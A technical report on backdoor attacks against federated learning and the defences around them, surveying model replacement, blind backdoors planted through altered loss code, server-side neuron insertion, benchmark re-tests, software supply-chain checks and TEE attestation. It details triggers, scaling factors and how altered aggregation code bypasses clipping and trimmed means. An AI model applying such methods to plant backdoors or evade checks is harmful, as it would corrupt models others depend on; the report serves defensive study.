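Altered code can bias the global model against a group just by excluding, or giving less weight to, the clients whose data represent that group. In *DIST-FL*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) excluded clients with truck images, and the resulting model recognised trucks poorly. Qin and colleagues suggest a commercial motive for such interference. An outside company that runs the server for a group of banks or hospitals might sabotage some members' updates to favour their rivals.

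Overall accuracy can conceal this harm. Suppose a model is right for 90% of all patients, and tampering reduces that to 50% for a group that makes up 5% of them. Overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%. Testing each group separately would reveal the problem, but the testers need to know which groups to compare.

A backdoor requires the most precise change. By equivocating, or sending different models to different hospitals, the attacker could deliver it to only one of the four. The other three could test their own copies thoroughly and find nothing, but comparing them with the fourth hospital's copy would reveal the difference.

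The categories can overlap. Kairouz and colleagues point out that an attack targeting a feature present in every test example reduces overall accuracy. They also describe "semantic" backdoors, in which the trigger is a natural feature of the input. For example, a model might label all green cars as birds without anyone adding a mark to the picture. If the trigger in a hospital model were a natural feature shared by a particular group of patients, the backdoor would also bias the model against that group.

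## What experiments show about backdoors in federated models

Researchers have planted backdoors in federated models many times, but nearly always from a client. *FAROS* (2026), a recent defence, makes the usual assumption that the attacker controls some clients and cannot interfere with the server's aggregation. Someone who has altered the aggregation library fully controls the aggregation but usually controls no clients. The client experiments still show how a backdoor behaves once it is in the global model, but they are less useful for judging how hard it is to put one there.

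### Model replacement

A client that simply trains on mislabelled examples has little effect under FedAvg, because averaging cancels most of its contribution and the rest soon fades from the global model. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack that overcomes this, called model replacement. The attacker starts from the current global model G, trains a backdoored model X, and sends the difference, X − G, multiplied by a factor γ that cancels the shrinking effect of the average. The new global model is then approximately X.

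Hospital A holds a tenth of the data, so its γ is 10. Suppose A wants to move the weight from 0.50 to 0.66. It sends an update of 10 × 0.16 = +1.6, which averaging reduces to +0.16. But the other three hospitals contribute +0.09, so the weight ends at 0.75 instead of 0.66. Late in training, honest updates largely cancel out, so this error shrinks. The attack therefore works best on a model that has nearly converged.

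Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks, with a γ of 100 in both. The first was image classification on CIFAR10, with 100 clients, of which the server picked ten per round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. The second was next-word prediction, trained on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users per round. The attacker wanted the model to predict a chosen word after a chosen opening, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". These triggers work without anyone altering the input.

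A single malicious client backdoored the global model in a single round. The attack success rate immediately rose to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task did not change. Ordinary data poisoning failed completely in the same test. One update could insert ten word backdoors at once, each with a success rate of at least 90%, and reduced main-task accuracy by less than 1%.

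An attacker who controls more clients has more chances to submit a malicious update. On CIFAR10, model replacement with 1% of the clients was as effective as data poisoning with 20%. On Reddit, about eight malicious users achieved an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds, even though the server would pick one of them only about once in those rounds. Data poisoning needed far more users for a similar effect. The paper's introduction puts the number at 400, but its results section puts it at 2.5% of users, or about 2,000.

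The image results come from a narrow test. For each feature, the researchers held back three photographs and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of them. They gave every other image with that feature to the attacker. The backdoor faded faster when honest clients had similar images.

An attacker in the aggregator would not need to scale up a malicious update. The more important result for this case is that a model can learn a hidden task without visibly getting worse at its main one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the spare capacity of large neural networks, and that capacity is the same whoever changes the weights. But their attacker trained the backdoored model on a client's own data, which in the CIFAR10 test was 640 ordinary images plus the backdoor images. An aggregator normally has no such data.

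### Altered training code whose author sees nothing

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, studied an attacker who resembles the author of a malicious package. The attacker changes only the code that computes the loss in a training library, and an operator then uses the library to train a model centrally on private data. The attacker knows the task and the general kind of data, but never sees the training examples, the running code or the finished model.

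The altered code makes its own triggered examples from whatever data passes through it, for instance by overlaying a small pattern on an image and changing the label. It then returns a combined loss:

ℓ = α₀ · ℓ_main + α₁ · ℓ_backdoor

Here ℓ_main is the normal loss and ℓ_backdoor is the loss on the triggered examples. The rest of the training program is unchanged, but each correction it makes now improves the model on both tasks. The attacker can't tune α₀ and α₁ in advance for an unseen model, so the code calculates them during training with a standard method for balancing conflicting objectives.

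| Main task | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Main accuracy, clean → backdoored | Attack success, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects (trained from scratch) | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects (fine-tuned) | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects (fine-tuned) | A toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
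| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | Multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Count faces | One pixel | Identify four chosen people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Rate film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The largest loss of main accuracy was 0.4 percentage points, too little to alert an operator.

The libraries' own tests would not have caught the change either. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at three popular PyTorch libraries and found that the tests checked the dimensions of the loss but not its value. A person reading the code could find the change. The change also uses extra time and memory, but these vary so much between machines and settings that an operator would need a reliable baseline to notice the increase.

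The experiment shows that an attacker can plant a working backdoor just by getting code into a library, without ever logging in to the machine that runs it. That finding is relevant to aggregation software, but the method itself does not transfer, because it requires training examples and labels to pass through the altered code. In federated learning, they pass through the clients' code, while an aggregation library handles only weights, sample counts and settings.

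One partial exception is a system in which the server also sends clients the training program. Altered server software could change the program's loss computation, which clients would then run on their real data. But every client would have a copy of the program and could inspect it.

### How an aggregator could do without training data

An attacker in the aggregator has three ways to make up for the missing examples. The simplest is to recruit a client that trains a backdoored model on its own data and sends in the update. The altered code gives that update full weight, so the client doesn't need to scale it, but the attacker again depends on a participant.

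The attacker could also calculate the change beforehand and hide it in the library. But the weights in a neural network work in combination, so a change that plants a backdoor in one version of the model may do nothing, or cause obvious damage, once honest training has altered the other weights.

The remaining option is to use substitute data, such as public images. Tekgul and colleagues used artificial images for their watermark. In *DABS* (2023), Sun, Li and colleagues used public images for an attack, and described their work as the first to consider a malicious server that backdoors a federated model.

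In this attack, the server uses unlabeled public images to train a network only one neuron wide in each layer. The network produces a large output when an image contains the trigger and almost none otherwise. The server then overwrites a matching strip of the global model with this network. Because the strip works largely independently of the rest of the model, the server needs to know the model's architecture but nothing about the clients' data. This also avoids much of the difficulty with precomputed changes.

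Sun and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and took the public images from another collection, Tiny-ImageNet. They started the attack once the model had converged, which took about 50 rounds when every client had a similar mix of images and about 100 when most clients had only one or two kinds. The server then reinserted the strip every ten rounds. They compared this with a server that inserted the strip only once, at the end of training, and with a single malicious client that attacked in every round. Each cell below gives the final attack success rate, then the loss of ordinary accuracy in percentage points.

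| Attack | White patch, similar data | White patch, uneven data | Logo, similar data | Logo, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client poisons its data | 100% / 1.75 | 0.02% / 5.98 | 12.34% / 1.47 | 13.27% / 5.94 |
| Client inserts the strip | 99.92% / 0.93 | 84.08% / 3.28 | 8.89% / 1.24 | 12.55% / 3.64 |
| Server inserts it once | 96.84% / 3.29 | 100% / 0.28 | 99.60% / 7.85 | 99.81% / 0.54 |
| Server inserts it every ten rounds | 100% / 0.42 | 100% / 0.17 | 99.76% / 0.26 | 99.86% / 0.23 |

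The server attack succeeded in all four settings, while the client attacks mostly failed with the logo. Some of the client attacks' high final success rates are misleading because the rates fluctuated severely from round to round. Adding more malicious clients did not raise the success rate in the logo test, and it reduced accuracy.

Inserting the backdoor repeatedly lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but inserting it only once lowered accuracy by up to 7.85 points. This is probably because the clients' training restored accuracy between insertions, although Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

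This small experiment used one model architecture and one set of client data. Sun and colleagues call the attack difficult to detect, but their only evidence is the small loss of accuracy. They did not test whether a client could find the inserted neurons, and their method is far simpler than the theoretical constructions for backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Together, this experiment and Tekgul and colleagues' watermark show that a server without client data can make a small image model respond to a trigger. Neither experiment covered text or medical scans.

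### Later tests find many client attacks weaker

Some published success rates depend on favourable settings or on mistakes in the code. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 14 published attacks and 17 defences in one framework to compare them fairly. Most of the original attack programs added the trigger after image preprocessing, a stage that a real attacker could not reach. The official code for the A3FL attack allowed impossible pixel values, and correcting this made the attack significantly less effective. Another team had trained and tested its backdoor on the same data.

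Dao and colleagues gave the attacker a tenth of the clients and let the server select clients at random. After the model had converged, the attack ran for 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. The table shows their results under FedAvg for CIFAR10 and FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. "Success" is the attack's average success rate over its last 30 rounds, and "lasted" is the number of honest rounds afterwards in which that rate stayed above 50%.

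| Attack | CIFAR10 success | CIFAR10 lasted | FEMNIST success | FEMNIST lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Pattern split between clients | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Rare, unusual inputs as triggers | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| A3FL (optimised trigger) | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| IBA (optimised trigger) | 100% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

The split pattern did much worse than in the paper that introduced it. That paper assumed the server would select all the attackers together. When Dao and colleagues restored similar conditions, the attack became stronger and lasted longer.

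The A3FL and IBA attacks remained effective on CIFAR10, but not all of their success came from a backdoor. Both adjust the trigger to exploit weaknesses the model already has. Such triggers fooled the model on up to 60% of CIFAR10 test images before any poisoning. A tester who didn't measure that baseline would attribute all of a 100% success rate to the poisoning.

Model replacement also worked on text. Dao and colleagues tested it on Reddit data and on a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets, and its success rate stayed above 95% in both tests.

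Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data, with 1% to 10% of clients malicious. The simulated clients differed in their data, computing power and connections, so some trained less or failed to deliver their updates. The researchers averaged the success rate over the last tenth of training and measured how much it varied, rather than reporting only the final round.

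In idealised conditions, several attacks succeeded almost fully on many datasets. In realistic conditions, the results depended heavily on the data. On Texas hospital discharge records, only the attack with rare inputs was consistently effective, and three others were much weaker. On shopping records, the split-pattern attack reached a high success rate at one particular share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share. Several attacks still worked well on images, film reviews and news articles. A larger share of malicious clients did not always make attacks more effective.

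Random client selection explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server picks ten of 100 clients per round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to be 99% certain of having at least four malicious clients in a round. Some earlier papers instead assumed that a fixed number of attackers would take part.

Chen and colleagues found model replacement largely ineffective on the shopping records, which seems to conflict with the other study. However, they excluded scaled updates from their threat model, arguing that scaling damages ordinary accuracy and exposes the attacker, and model replacement depends on scaling to work. They also describe their preprint as incomplete and do not list the scaling values they used, so their result provides little evidence about attackers who do scale.

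### Constraints that disappear for an attacker in the server

Many of the conditions that weakened these attacks apply only to clients.

| Constraint | Malicious client | Altered aggregation code |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Can attack only when the server picks it | Runs in every round |
| Dilution | Has to overcome the average | Can change the model after averaging |
| Number of attackers | 1% to 10% of clients in the two studies | Needs no malicious client |
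| Coordination | Several clients may have to share a trigger | One program does everything |
| Time limit | Must finish before the server's deadline | Controls the deadline |
| Filters and clipping | May lose its update or have it shrunk | Can act afterwards or change the rule |
| Training data | Has its own | Usually has none |

Time limits matter for attacks that need extra computation. IBA makes each malicious client train a trigger generator until it reaches a set success rate, and Dao and colleagues warn that this could delay communication with the server. They name time limits as a practical constraint but do not report how much these limits weaken an attack. Altered server code is not subject to these limits, although much longer rounds might attract the operator's attention.

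Dao and colleagues tested a version of model replacement in which all the malicious clients sent scaled updates in the same round. On CIFAR10, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time under FedAvg. A trimmed mean reduced the success rate to 0.8%, and limiting the size of each update reduced it to zero. Both defences worked very well against malicious clients, but altered aggregation code can bypass them.

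The low success rates in the two studies are weak evidence that a server-side attack would fail, because they mostly measure how hard it is for a few clients to influence an average. A lack of training data would make a server-side attack harder, but neither study measured this effect because both considered only malicious clients.

For both kinds of attacker, the backdoor task can conflict with the main task, as the collapse on the shopping records shows. In one of the single insertions by Sun and colleagues' server, the model lost 7.85 points of accuracy. An attacker in the server still has to find a change that leaves ordinary performance intact.

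### How long a backdoor lasts

Training by honest clients gradually weakens a backdoor inserted by another client, as it does a watermark that the server inserts only once. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that common triggers lose their effect because they are closely tied to the main task, so honest updates on that task weaken them too.

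In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, the wording of a trigger greatly affected how long the backdoor lasted. Backdoors faded faster if they began with a common phrase, such as "like driving", or ended in a fairly rare word, such as "Jeep". Even that weak example lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors with rare openings lasted longer because 94% of the model's weights represent individual words, and clients update only the words that occur in their own posts. Large honest updates quickly overwrote backdoors planted early in training, but those planted near convergence tended to last a long time.

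Backdoors do not always fade steadily. In the image experiments, the success rate dropped soon after the attack and then rose again as honest training continued. A tester who checked during the drop could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

Dao and colleagues found that the server's learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves in each round, also affects how long a backdoor lasts. At a low rate of 0.1, the model learned a fixed-pattern backdoor more slowly than at a high rate, but kept it longer after the attack stopped. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6. The rate is set in the aggregation software, so someone who has altered that software also controls the rate.

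The attacks with zeros in the *BackFed* table had little lifespan to measure, because the split pattern never reached 50% on either dataset and the rare-input attack on CIFAR10 peaked at 50.5%. The zeros therefore do not mean that the model immediately forgot a working backdoor.

A malicious client can renew a fading backdoor only when the server selects that client again. In the Reddit experiment, the server would select any given user about once in 833 rounds, so a backdoor that a single user planted and that lasted 20 rounds would be active only about 2% of the time. Altered aggregation code can renew the backdoor every round, or every ten rounds as Sun and colleagues did, so that even a short-lived backdoor is always present.

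The code can also act in the last round, which a client cannot arrange to be in. No honest training follows that round. Sun and colleagues' single insertion at the end of training succeeded at least 96.84% of the time, although the loss of accuracy varied.

Removing the altered library stops it from renewing the backdoor but leaves the backdoor in the current model and its saved checkpoints. Further honest training may not remove it soon. In Dao and colleagues' text experiments, the backdoor's success rate was still above 95% 200 honest rounds after the attack ended.

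## Checking that the installed software is the reviewed software

An operator needs to catch an altered library before training starts, because a backdoor it plants can remain in the global model after the library is removed. Developers write the library's source code, a pipeline builds it into a package, a registry such as PyPI distributes the package, and the operator installs it on the server. Each check along the way compares two things that should match.

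| Stage | Check | Compares | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Code review | A proposed change | Its stated purpose |
| Build | Signed build record | The source and pipeline behind a package | The project's official ones |
| Build | Independent rebuild | The published package | A package someone else built from the same source |
| Publication | Transparency log | Signatures in a public record | Releases the maintainers know they made |
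| Installation | Hash pin | The downloaded file | The file the operator approved |

### Code review

In a code review, a second developer reads a change before the project accepts it. For an aggregation library, the reviewer might check that the clients' shares still add up to 1 and that nothing alters the result after averaging. Code review is the only check in the table that concerns what the code does. The others help establish that the server received the reviewed code.

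To check that the installed software is the reviewed software, the operator needs to know exactly which version the reviewers read. Projects usually label a release with a tag, such as "v1.5.2", but someone with access to the repository can later move the tag to different code. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, White and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can mislead anyone who rebuilds a package from its tag. A safer way to identify the version is by its hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. In practice, any change to the data produces a different hash.

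### A controlled build with a signed record

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework that grades how well a project protects its builds. Level 1 of its *Build* track requires provenance, a record of how the package was built. At level 2, a hosted build platform creates and signs that record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires the platform to be hardened against tampering during the build. Version 1.2 also has a separate track for source code.

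deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* lists the contents of a provenance record, which include the source repository, the commit (the exact version of the code) and details of the workflow that built the package. The record follows a format called in-toto, which ties these claims to a hash of the package. An operator can compare that hash with the downloaded file, and the repository and workflow with the project's official ones.

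Sigstore is a free service that lets maintainers sign packages without having to protect a private key for years, as signing used to require. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, the pipeline proves its identity, for example as a particular GitHub workflow, and receives a short-lived certificate. The pipeline then signs the package, and Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature.

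PyPI has accepted such signed statements, called attestations, since November 2024. It distinguishes a publish attestation, which proves that a package came through a particular registered publisher, from SLSA provenance, which attests to the original source location. A related feature, Trusted Publishing, lets a registered pipeline upload packages with short-lived tokens, so an attacker has no permanent token to steal. About 45,000 projects had set it up by November 2025, according to PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025).

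The main federated learning frameworks had not adopted Trusted Publishing or provenance by late 2026. The PyPI pages for Flower 1.43.0, NVIDIA's NVFlare 2.9.1, OpenFL 1.9 and PySyft 0.10.2 list neither, so an operator who installs one of these releases from PyPI has no attestation there to check. Flower's upload details indicate that an automated pipeline published the release, probably using a stored token.

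Apple's *pfl*, a framework for simulating federated learning, shows that adopting publish attestations is feasible. Both files of version 0.6.0 have them, along with entries in a transparency log, but Apple does not intend the framework for other organisations' live deployments.

NVFlare signs the startup kits it gives to servers and clients. According to NVIDIA, the signature comes from the federation's root certificate authority and protects the integrity of each kit. The signature does not show how NVIDIA built the NVFlare package on PyPI.

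### When a valid signature does not help

A signature shows who signed a file, but the signer may be an attacker using a maintainer's credentials. Requiring a provenance record from the project's pipeline therefore protects an operator better than accepting any valid signature. In the April attack on PyTorch Lightning, the attacker uploaded the malicious versions from outside the project's pipeline. If the project had always published provenance, an operator who required a record from that pipeline could have rejected them.

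In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages that can refuse a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one had. This rule works only if the project has published such evidence before. In a census of malware advisories, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had any. Santos-Grueiro also replayed the rule on reconstructed attacks that used stolen credentials. It flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past the rule by adding evidence.

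Checking the signer's identity is stricter but can produce many alerts. A rule that compared the full identity raised an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two releases signed this way, mainly because the certificates also name the branch or tag, which can change between ordinary releases. An operator could instead compare only the repository and workflow.

Even a strict identity check fails if the attacker controls the official pipeline, as in the October attack on LiteLLM.

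A provenance record might not have exposed the false repository behind that release either. Dietrich and colleagues found that a record for another package, *freezegun*, listed the commit that started the release workflow rather than the later commit that set the new version number. Similarly, LiteLLM's record could have listed the real repository while the workflow fetched code from the false one.

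### Pinning dependencies by hash

An operator who has approved Flower 1.43.0 can record the hash of its installation file, which begins with 0ceb3b06. During each installation, the installer hashes the file it downloaded and stops if the result differs from the recorded hash. A lock file stores these hashes for the library and all its dependencies.

A hash pin blocks an unexpected new release, regardless of who signed it. An operator who had pinned PyTorch Lightning 2.6.1 would not have received 2.6.2, and a server with a pinned LiteLLM image would not have pulled the malicious build labeled "latest". Pins also protect packages that reach a hospital indirectly, through an internal mirror or on a disk. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, point out that a registry's security controls do not automatically protect packages delivered this way.

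A pin preserves whatever version the operator approved, even if it is malicious or vulnerable. If the operator created the lock file while a malicious release was available, every later installation would fetch the same malicious file. An operator who stayed on NVFlare 2.7.1 would still have the flaw that NVIDIA fixed in 2.7.2.

Operators therefore have to update their pinned versions, and waiting is usually safer than updating on the day of a release. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, a strict one-day waiting period would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases. This works only if someone finds the malicious code within the day, which is less likely for altered aggregation code than for a credential stealer. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes.

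### How independent rebuilders expose a tampered build machine

Reproducible Builds, a project that promotes the practice, calls a build reproducible if any party can create bit-for-bit identical files from the same source code, build environment and instructions. A rebuilder then checks a release as follows:

1. The project publishes the source code and records the build environment, including the exact versions of the build tools and dependencies.
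2. The rebuilder downloads that source and recreates the environment on a separate machine.
3. The rebuilder builds the package and calculates its hash.
4. The rebuilder compares this hash with the hash of the official package.
5. If they differ, the rebuilder looks for the cause, often with a tool called diffoscope that shows where two files differ.

Suppose an attacker controls the official build machine and makes it insert a line that adds 0.05 to the hospitals' average. The public source remains clean, so a reviewer finds nothing, and the official package carries a valid signature. But three universities rebuild the package from the public source and all get the same hash, which differs from the official package's hash. To hide the change, the attacker would have to compromise the rebuilders too or put the line in the public source, where a reviewer could see it.

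A rebuild could have exposed the October attack on LiteLLM because the official source was clean, but it would not expose malicious code that an insider added to the source, since every rebuilder would reproduce it. Rebuilders can also agree on a bad result if they all use the same compromised compiler, so it helps if they obtain their tools independently.

The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, requires reproducible builds from projects that want an automated pipeline to build and sign their releases. These projects must also document how to rebuild the files independently.

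### Why machine-learning software is hard to reproduce

Two builds of the same source can differ for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp, a folder name or the order of files in an archive. Removing these differences takes sustained work. *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) reports that a decade of small repairs across Debian, a Linux distribution, raised its share of reproducible packages from 24% to 96%.

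Python packages are far behind. Dietrich and colleagues used two automated tools, macaron and oss-rebuild, to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular PyPI packages. All were written purely in Python, which makes them easier to rebuild.

| Result | macaron | oss-rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt successfully | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| Identical to the published file | 1,092 | 1,131 |
| Identical, as a share of successful rebuilds | 15.4% | 19.1% |
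| Identical, as a share of all releases | 10.5% | 10.8% |

A mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. Many differences came from a small file that names the build tool and its version. Each package also lists its files' hashes, so a change in one file changes that list.

Dietrich and colleagues wrote a program, *daleq4py*, that ignores differences they judged harmless, such as comments and the versions of trusted build tools. Among rebuilds whose source matched the published package, it accepted 60.2% of macaron's and 78.9% of oss-rebuild's as equivalent, leaving fewer cases for a person to examine. But the researchers checked the program's rules by hand rather than proving them correct, so a mistaken rule could hide a malicious change.

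Some packages cannot be rebuilt automatically, including two LiteLLM releases from before the October attack. For one, oss-rebuild did not support the project's build tool, and for the other, macaron could not obtain a package that the build required.

Neither tool attempted the 1,731 releases that contained compiled code, which usually works on only one type of machine. Numerical libraries contain such code. PyTorch 2.15.0 comes in separate files for different Python versions, operating systems and processors. Its build also depends on the C++ compiler, NVIDIA's CUDA software for graphics processors, other mathematical libraries and various settings. Anyone rebuilding it would have to match all of these.

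The Flower, NVFlare, OpenFL and PySyft packages are all in the platform-independent format that these tools can compare. A federation may therefore find it practical to rebuild the aggregator code that selects clients and applies the weights, but the compiled libraries that carry out the arithmetic are much harder to check.

Checking takes more work when the software has many dependencies. depscope's *syft* lists 112 for PySyft 0.9.5, an older version, though some may be optional. If they could be reproduced at the same rate as the packages that Dietrich and colleagues studied, only about 12 would match the published files exactly, and an attacker would need to alter only one of the others.

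### What a transparency log adds

A transparency log lets maintainers look for signatures they did not make. Each new entry changes a single hash that covers the whole log, so anyone who saved an earlier hash can detect whether someone has since removed or rewritten an entry. If a hospital rejects packages without a log entry, an attacker who signs a special version for that hospital must also create a public log entry for it.

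The LiteLLM attacker deleted the pipeline's records, but could not have deleted an entry from such a log without being detected. Investigators could have used the entry to establish what the pipeline signed and when.

A log does not block anything by itself. The malicious LiteLLM package was available for less than two hours, so a maintainer who checked the log once a day could have been too late. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* notes that Sigstore's log does not record which registry distributed a package. A release uploaded with a stolen password and no signature would not appear in the log.

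### The checks against the four routes of compromise

| Check | Malicious release with stolen credentials | Flaw in the server's software | Compromised build pipeline | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | No, if the code is only in the package | May find the flaw beforehand | No, if the source stays clean | Yes, if an independent reviewer notices the change |
| Signed build record | Only if the operator requires the official pipeline | No | No, the pipeline can sign the altered package | No, if the insider uses the normal process |
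| Hash pin | Blocks releases after the pinned one | No | Blocks releases after the pinned one | Only if the insider cannot change the pin |
| Independent rebuild | Yes, if the build is reproducible | No | Yes, if the source is clean and the build is reproducible | Only if the change is missing from the source |
| Transparency log | Leaves evidence if the attacker signs | No | Leaves evidence | Leaves evidence of a signed release |

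A hash pin keeps out a new release until the operator is ready to examine it, and an independent rebuild then helps the operator decide whether to approve it. The operator's deployment pipeline also needs protection, because anyone who controls it can replace both the package and the pin.

None of the package checks cover configuration. An administrator could shorten the waiting time to exclude hospital B while running the approved library with the correct hash. The hospitals could also review the settings and pin a hash of them, but someone other than that administrator would have to control the approved value.

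These checks also cannot show that reviewed code is harmless. If a reviewer overlooks a faulty condition in a filter, every later check will still pass, because the server received the same code that was reviewed. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) likewise warns against treating a signed build record as automatic proof that a system is safe.

An operator can find any edits to the installed files by comparing them with the hashes listed in a trusted copy of the package. This check would not find a change that an attacker made only in memory, so the server could be running altered code even if every hash matches.

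## Attesting the code that runs on the server

A hospital that sends an update to an aggregator normally has to take the operator's word for what software is running there. Even if the operator has checked the installed files, the hospital did not see the check. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can give the hospital its own evidence of what is running. A TEE is an area of a computer that the processor protects, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or change the code and data inside.

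A TEE can also prove to a distant party which program it loaded and in what state that program started, a process called remote attestation (Srinivas, Cormode et al., *Federated Analytics in Practice*, 2024).

### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose the four hospitals have agreed on a version of the aggregation software. They record its measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code as the TEE will load it. Hospital B can then check the server before it sends an update:

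1. The server loads the software into the TEE, and the hardware calculates the measurement.
2. The software creates a pair of keys inside the TEE. The private key never leaves it, and the server passes the public key to B.
3. B sends the server a challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
4. The hardware signs a statement, often called a quote, that contains the measurement, the challenge and a hash of the public key.
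5. B checks the signature with the processor manufacturer's certificate. It also checks that the challenge is its own, that the hash matches the public key it received, and that the measurement equals the approved value.
6. If every check succeeds, B encrypts its update so that only the software inside the TEE can decrypt it, and sends it. If any check fails, B sends nothing.

The challenge stops the operator from reusing a quote made before someone altered the software. Including the key in the quote stops the operator from showing B a genuine TEE and then receiving the update on a different machine.

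Real systems vary these steps. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage et al., 2024) describes Google's design, in which phones can download a stored quote instead of sending a challenge. The phones reject any encryption key that is outside its validity period.

These steps protect B's update on its way into the TEE. To guard against a backdoor, B also needs to know that the model it gets back came from the same TEE. The software in the TEE could return the model over the same encrypted connection or sign it with a key held inside the TEE. Without either safeguard, the server could change a correct weight of 0.61 to 0.66 before sending the model to B.

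### How much software each kind of TEE makes the client trust

The client has to trust all the software inside the TEE, because any of it might be able to alter the average. How much software that includes depends on the hardware.

| Hardware | What it protects | Software the client has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | A process, or part of one | The code loaded into the protected area |
| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The aggregation software, the firmware, the operating system and all other programs in the virtual machine |
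| Confidential GPU | Work on a graphics processor attached to a protected virtual machine | Everything in the virtual machine, plus the GPU's driver and firmware |

An enclave is SGX's protected area. The server's operating system stays outside it, so someone with full control of that system should still be unable to change the average. According to Microsoft, enclaves can protect against an organisation's own administrators as well as the cloud company. But an enclave cannot call the operating system directly. *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* explains that developers have to rewrite an application for SGX or add software that handles this for them.

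One such tool is Gramine, which Kowalczyk, Kuvaiskii and colleagues describe as a way to run an entire unmodified Linux application in an enclave. This is convenient, but it loses much of the advantage of a small enclave, because the enclave must also contain Python, numerical libraries and the federated learning server's other dependencies. A malicious version of any of them could change the result.

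A protected virtual machine runs ordinary applications without changes, but it includes a complete operating system. The cloud company should be unable to look inside, but an administrator with a login can. The operator therefore has to disable logins or persuade the clients to trust that administrator.

On AMD SEV-SNP, Google's design can use either a small custom kernel or containers on Linux. The custom kernel keeps Linux out of the TEE, so reviewers have less code to read, but it is relatively slow and existing software is hard to port to it. Containers on Linux are faster and make porting easier, but the client must also trust a Linux kernel and distribution.

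A confidential GPU extends a protected virtual machine, so the client needs evidence about both the CPU and the GPU. NVIDIA's federated learning system checks the CPU first and then the GPU. A server that only averages updates may not need a GPU, and NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI Deployment Guide* lists one as optional.

### A library altered before or after approval

Suppose the hospitals approve a clean aggregation library, and an attacker later edits it on the server to add 0.05 to every average. When the server next starts, the hardware measures the edited code and gets a different hash. All four hospitals compare it with the approved value and refuse to send their updates. Training stops, but the attacker has not changed the model.

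The attacker could also publish the same change in a new release before the hospitals approve that release. If nobody notices the extra line, the hospitals approve a measurement of code that includes it. The TEE then correctly proves that it is running the approved code. All the checks succeed in every round, and the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.66 instead of 0.61.

| Where the attacker makes the change | Does the measurement differ from the approved value? | Result |
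|---|---|---|
| In the library on the server, after approval | Yes, when the server restarts | Clients refuse to connect |
| In a release, before approval | No | Clients connect to the altered library |
| In memory, from outside the TEE | No | The hardware should block the change |
| In memory, through a flaw in software inside the TEE | No | Clients stay connected to the altered program |

The last row includes unsafe deserialisation, a flaw that a client's message can exploit to run the attacker's code inside the TEE. The measurement describes the program as it started, so it stays the same when the running program changes.

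Software built from ordinary instructions can include a poisoned release. The example in NVIDIA's *Confidential Azure Container Instances Deployment Guide* installs the *nvflare* package without naming a version, so the build takes the latest release from the registry. The operator then generates a security policy from the finished container images. If that release were malicious, the policy would allow it.

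The approved measurement must be based on evidence about the software, such as a source review, dependencies pinned by hash, and independent rebuilds that produce the same measurement. If the operator instead copies the measurement from a running server, a later match shows only that the server has not changed since then.

The clients also need to get the approved value from a source the server's operator does not control. Eichner and colleagues describe building it into the client software or obtaining it over another trustworthy channel. If the server supplied both the quote and the approved value, an attacker could replace them together.

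Some systems accept any program signed by a chosen developer, so that clients don't need a new hash for every update. SGX supports both approaches. Wu and colleagues explain that an enclave has one identity, MRENCLAVE, based on a hash of its code, and another, MRSIGNER, based on the developer's signature. A hospital that checked only MRSIGNER would accept a malicious library if an attacker got the developer to sign it.

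Checking the exact code is safer but slows updates. When the operator fixes a security flaw, the new version has a new measurement, and the hospitals have to approve that measurement before they can reconnect. They should also withdraw approval from the old version, or an attacker could restart it and exploit the flaw.

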